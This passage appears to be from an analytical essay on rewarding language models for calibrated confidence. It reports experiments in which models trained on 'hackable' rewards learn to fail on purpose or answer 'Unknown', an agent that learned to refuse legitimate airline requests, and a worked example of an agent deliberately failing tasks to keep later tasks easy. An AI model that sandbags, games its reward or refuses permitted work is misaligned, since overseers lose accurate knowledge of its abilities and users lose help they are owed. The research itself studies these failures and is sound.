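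| Training reward | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Math: right answers | Math: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The error penalty barely reduced accuracy. Without it, the model seems to have claimed near certainty every time. An agent that is right 63% of the time and always says 100% has a calibration error of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. Damani and colleagues report the same figures for the model trained without the penalty.

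A model that gave 62% confidence on every question would also have an error close to zero, so the trained model's error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. The constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model's AUROC was 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. It had therefore learned how often it succeeds on average and, to a lesser degree, which answers to doubt.

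Damani and colleagues also trained a second model of the same size to estimate whether each answer from the correctness-only model was right. On HotpotQA, it did about as well as the model that judged its own answers. On math, it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). Developers who can run two models may prefer this approach, at least where the questions resemble the training questions.

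Rewarding calibration mattered much more than instructing the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained for calibration to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long.

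Calibration is harder on unfamiliar questions. On six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and math, the HotpotQA model trained for calibration had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training, so its stated confidence was still about 20 points off on average. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence in contradictory answers could add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues tried to improve the math model by first showing it 500 examples of careful doubt written by a larger model. This reduced its calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

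Strictly, a stated confidence of this kind estimates the chance that the checker will accept the answer. On HotpotQA, the checker required an exact match, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong, and the model had an incentive to lower its confidence whenever the wording was uncertain. Tan and colleagues warn that such checking errors can bias the confidence a model learns.

### When accuracy counts for too much

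At k = 1, the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues also tried rewards without that protection, but they did not show clearly that a model had exploited one. Tan and colleagues looked directly for such exploitation.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, with "hackable" rewards, under which an agent can gain by failing, and with rewards that meet their condition for ruling this out. One dataset was another version of HotpotQA, from which they removed two source documents at random. Questions that lost one or both of the documents they depended on were harder. The table gives the share of right answers by difficulty and the Brier score over all questions.

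| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| Correctness minus Brier score (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.20 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.12 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.23 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.04 |
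| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

At k = 2, an agent does better by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. The model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than it did with correctness-only training, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. With the logarithmic score at a weight of 1, giving up is worthwhile below a 65% chance, and the losses were larger, from 68% on easy questions to 90% on hard ones. When the Brier score was its only reward, the model learned to get everything wrong. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with hackable rewards sometimes gave up by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

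A developer who looked only at the forecasts would have preferred the models that gave up on answering. Their Brier scores were better, and AUROC rose from 0.53 after correctness-only training to 0.89 at k = 2 and 0.97 with the full-weight logarithmic score. These models could easily predict which answers would be wrong because they had stopped trying to answer.

Checking overall accuracy before and after training might not have revealed the problem either. The untrained model got 28.1% of the questions right and the k = 2 model got 28.6%, while calibration improved greatly. Only a comparison with the correctness-only model, which reached 42.0%, shows how much the penalty reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that a model may neglect one kind of question even while its overall accuracy rises, so a developer should compare results by difficulty.

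The logarithmic score with a weight of 0.19 is unsafe in theory because it can reward a model for giving up, but accuracy barely changed. By Tan and colleagues' formula, giving up earns a higher reward only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%. A model that abandons such questions loses hardly any right answers, so the harm would be difficult to detect even if it occurred. They suggest limiting the model's stated confidence to between 0.5% and 99.5%, which removes this incentive.

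The damage from hackable rewards varied widely between datasets. On BigMath, a collection of math problems, the k = 2 model got 31.9% of the hard questions right, compared with 32.3% for the correctness-only model. On DeepMath-103K, another math collection, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to later work.

Part of the explanation may be how success is spread across questions. If a model almost always solves some math problems and never solves others, it loses no correct answers by giving up on the second group. On HotpotQA with missing documents, many correct answers probably come from guesses that had a moderate chance of being right, and a model that gives up loses those answers. The model's starting skill may also matter. At k = 2, training rewards a model for getting worse at any kind of question that it answers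 correctly less than 25% of the time, so a model that starts below that level may stop trying before it learns anything.

One safe reward, which penalizes overstatement much more heavily than understatement, still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%. It gave the model no incentive to fail on purpose, but a weaker incentive to improve. Raising the model's chance of success from 40% to 41% adds 0.010 to its expected score under correctness-only training, 0.008 at k = 1 and about 0.005 under this reward.

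A weaker incentive to give answers that are probably wrong may also explain the results for a second model, Qwen3-4B. According to another AI model that judged its responses, it declined to answer 27% of hard HotpotQA questions before training, 6% after correctness-only training, 25% at k = 1 and 53% at k = 2. Its accuracy on those questions was 21.3% after correctness-only training and 18.9% at k = 1. Some users would give up a few lucky guesses for a model that admits when it doesn't know. Whether a model should decline or guess with low confidence depends on what the answer is for, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

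Which safe reward is used affects the direction of any remaining error. On the HotpotQA questions, the 3B model's average confidence was too high by 55 points after correctness-only training, 23 points under a safe reward that is very lenient toward overstatement, and 6 points at k = 1. The pattern was similar for the other models and datasets, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

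### Agents that work in many steps

Most confidence training scores a single answer, but an agent that works in many steps can revise its forecast as it goes. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The trainer scored each step by how far the attempt's result and the accuracy of that step's confidence exceeded the group's average, with equal weight on the two parts (k = 1).

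Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 19 to 20% of its tasks after training, compared with 20% before, so the improvement in its forecasts did not come from failing more often.

Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that they usually fail, as Hathidara acknowledges. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Training reduced average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

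The first three steps of each attempt are a better test, because a long attempt counts no more than a short one. On these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting showed no such gains. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the figures might differ somewhat if the training were repeated.

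The agent had learned to recognize tasks it was likely to fail, but in ALFWorld it did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it got better at comparing attempts during the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara checked how much of the trained model's confidence merely reflected how long an attempt had run. The table gives AUROCs for the model's confidence and for a formula that uses only step number and output length. The fourth column shows how well the trained model's confidence did after he removed what the formula could explain.

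| Setting | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | After training, with step and length removed | Step and length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| WebShop, a simulated online store | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Removing step and length reduces the trained model's advantage over guessing by between a tenth and a third, so most of what it learned is something else. But the simple formula did better than the trained confidence in two of the three settings, and it takes almost no compute to run.

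The form of the confidence reward hardly affected how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures. On WebShop, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, including an improper one that penalized the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't show whether the improper penalty pushed them toward 0 and 100%, as theory predicts.

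The details of the reward mattered more for calibration. Two of the four versions in the live ALFWorld experiment included a small bonus for stating a confidence near 50%, to keep the agent from always saying 0% or 100%. In the simpler of the two, an agent that believed its chance of success was 5.7% would earn the most by saying about 18%. The two versions with the bonus had calibration errors of about 0.115, compared with about 0.054 for the versions without it.

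Researchers often score the average of an agent's forecasts over a run, which can reward the agent for misstating its confidence. Suppose that in a two-step run an agent says 50% at the first step and then, after a promising discovery, believes 70%. If it says 70%, its average is only 60%, so it does better to say 90%, which brings the average to 70%. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by scoring each forecast separately against the final result and adding up the scores with fixed weights. They prove that an agent gets the best expected score only if it states its true chance of success at every step. Their usual weights decline over the run and give a long run no more total weight than a short one. In a ten-step run, the first forecast counts for 18% of the total and the last for 2%.

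One study used the logarithmic rule to evaluate a model, Gemma 4 31B, not to train one. In 201 customer-service conversations, the model almost always gave its chance of success as 90%, 95% or 100%. Correcting these forecasts statistically barely changed AUROC but improved the run score, which is based on the logarithmic rule, by 5.67. The original forecasts scored far worse than stating the average success rate every time, and the corrected ones scored only 0.008 better than that baseline. AUROC alone would not have shown how misleading the original forecasts were, and a user might have relied on them to decide when to step in.

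On WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues could use hit the step limit without a result. These were about three times as long as the finished runs, so ignoring them would have left out many of the harder tasks. The exact version of their score handles a fixed limit, but it assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run was going. That assumption is false if a monitor stops runs that seem likely to fail.

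Stopping a run based on the agent's own forecast would also distort training. Suppose the agent earns 1 for success minus its Brier score, and the developer ends any run, as a failure, when the forecast drops below 20%. An agent with a 15% chance of success loses 0.0225 if it reports 15%, because the run ends. If it reports 20%, it keeps working and expects to gain 0.02. Any agent with a chance between 10% and 20% scores better on average by reporting 20%. A factory manager who can get extra machines by promising more has the same reason to exaggerate.

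Training can also use forecasts without rewarding their accuracy. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict their own next few actions, using only successful attempts as examples. The agents did not estimate their chance of success. The extra training raised the success rate from 41.7% to 55.4% on tasks that use everyday apps, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on simulated science experiments.

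On airline customer-service tasks, however, success fell from 26.2% to 16.2%. In 38% of those tasks, the right response was to leave the booking database unchanged, so an agent could succeed by refusing the customer's request. Early in training, the agent succeeded on 52% of these tasks but only 9% of those that required a change. Its successful attempts were therefore mostly refusals, and training on them taught it to refuse when it should have acted. A manager penalized for forecast errors may similarly prefer a predictable product, but the agent's shift toward safer work came from the choice of training examples.

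### How a trained model differs from a paid person

For models and people alike, the highest-scoring forecast depends only on the reward and the chance of success. Tan and colleagues' k = 2 model gave up most on the questions where giving up was most rewarded, as a manager trying to maximize a bonus would. Models and people differ in how they come to behave this way.

Unlike a manager who wants money and works out from the formula how to earn it, a model need not want its reward or know that there is one. The trainer makes high-scoring behavior more common, so training can reinforce only what the model already does from time to time. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hard questions before any training, which gave plenty of examples for a reward that favored giving up to reinforce. A model that never declined might take much longer to learn to, even under the same reward. The reward formula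 alone is therefore not enough to predict how quickly a loophole will appear.

A model can also gradually start to fail without planning to. A principal might appeal to people's honesty to prevent deliberate failure, but a model's developer has to correct the reward or find the failures afterwards.

The manager's bonus applies to every forecast her ministry relies on, but a model usually earns no reward after training ends. Users depend on its calibration carrying over to new questions. In Damani and colleagues' results, calibration error was 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.03 on familiar ones, which gives some idea of how much calibration is lost.

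People paid against a target gain from a low forecast, so a forecast bonus has to raise their forecasts. But most of the models in these experiments started out far too confident, and the error penalty lowered their forecasts. Their training had rewarded right answers and ignored their stated confidence, and overconfidence did not earn them an easier target.

Risk aversion leads a manager to lower her forecast, but it has no clear counterpart in training. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that scores 0.2 above average pushes the model toward repeating it about as strongly as an attempt that scores 0.2 below average pushes the model away. Training therefore favors the highest average score, and the developer doesn't have to guess how cautious each agent is or pay in lottery tickets.

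Some algorithms change how much a success counts. Yu and colleagues describe a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and divides each score by how widely the scores vary. If one attempt in six succeeds, its success counts for 2.2, compared with 0.83 without the division. If three in six succeed, each success counts for 1 instead of 0.5. The division gives extra weight to rare successes, which changes what the training rewards, much as a manager's attitude to risk changes what she gains from her bonus. Tan and colleagues left out the division.

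### Could a ratchet arise?

Scoring each attempt against its group's average creates something like a rising target. If two attempts in six succeed, a success is 0.67 above average. If the model improves and five in six succeed, a success is only 0.17 above average and a failure is 0.83 below it. A manager might hold back if her target rose with her results, but the trainer never penalizes an attempt for raising the average that later attempts have to beat. In every group, a success still scores higher than a failure, so training keeps pushing toward success.

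The same is true if the developer moves the model to harder tasks once it has mastered the easy ones, provided that training scores each task separately. A failed attempt at an easy task scores 0, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. The model gets no credit for the possibility that failing might have kept later tasks easier.

This changes if one training episode contains a series of tasks and the trainer rewards the total. Suppose there are 20 tasks. The agent always succeeds on easy ones if it tries, but two successes in a row make all the remaining tasks hard, with a 30% chance of success. An agent that always tries succeeds on the first two tasks and about 5 of the other 18, or about 7 in total. One that deliberately fails every second task except the last keeps getting easy tasks and succeeds on 11.

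| Agent's behavior | Total if only success counts | Total if the agent also loses its Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Fails every second easy task | 11 | 11 |

The error penalty makes holding back more attractive. An agent that fails on purpose can forecast 0% and avoid the penalty, while an honest agent is penalized on hard tasks because it can't be sure whether it will succeed. Similarly, a factory manager who limits her output to 105 units can forecast it perfectly. Setting k at 1 removes the gain from failing a single task, but an agent can still gain if failing gets it easier tasks later.

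Tighter limits could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent's time limit for a second task is one and a half times as long as it took on the first. If it finishes the first task in 40 minutes, it has 60 minutes for the second and fails if it needs 80. If it had waited until the 60-minute mark to finish the first task, it would have had 90. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes finished early and then waited until the requested time was up, though it was trying to match that time and no later limit depended on how long it took.

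Tan and colleagues show that a model will learn to underperform on a task when the reward for that task favors failure. This is not evidence of a ratchet, because the model gained nothing later by failing. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Hathidara let the result of one task change the difficulty or limits of the next, so their experiments can't show whether a model would hold back for that reason. Outside training, a model could also hold back if it understood that good results would bring harder work and had some reason to avoid it. If it did so without being rewarded, the developer's formula would be a poor guide to its behavior.

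A direct test would take fairly little compute with a small model. Researchers could train one copy on episodes in which success brings harder tasks and another on episodes that become harder on a fixed schedule, then compare how often each succeeds on the easy tasks that both can solve. If the first copy does worse, they could repeat the test with an error penalty to see whether the penalty widens the gap, as it does in the 20-task example. They would have to measure results as well as forecasts, since an agent that plans its failures would be almost perfectly calibrated.
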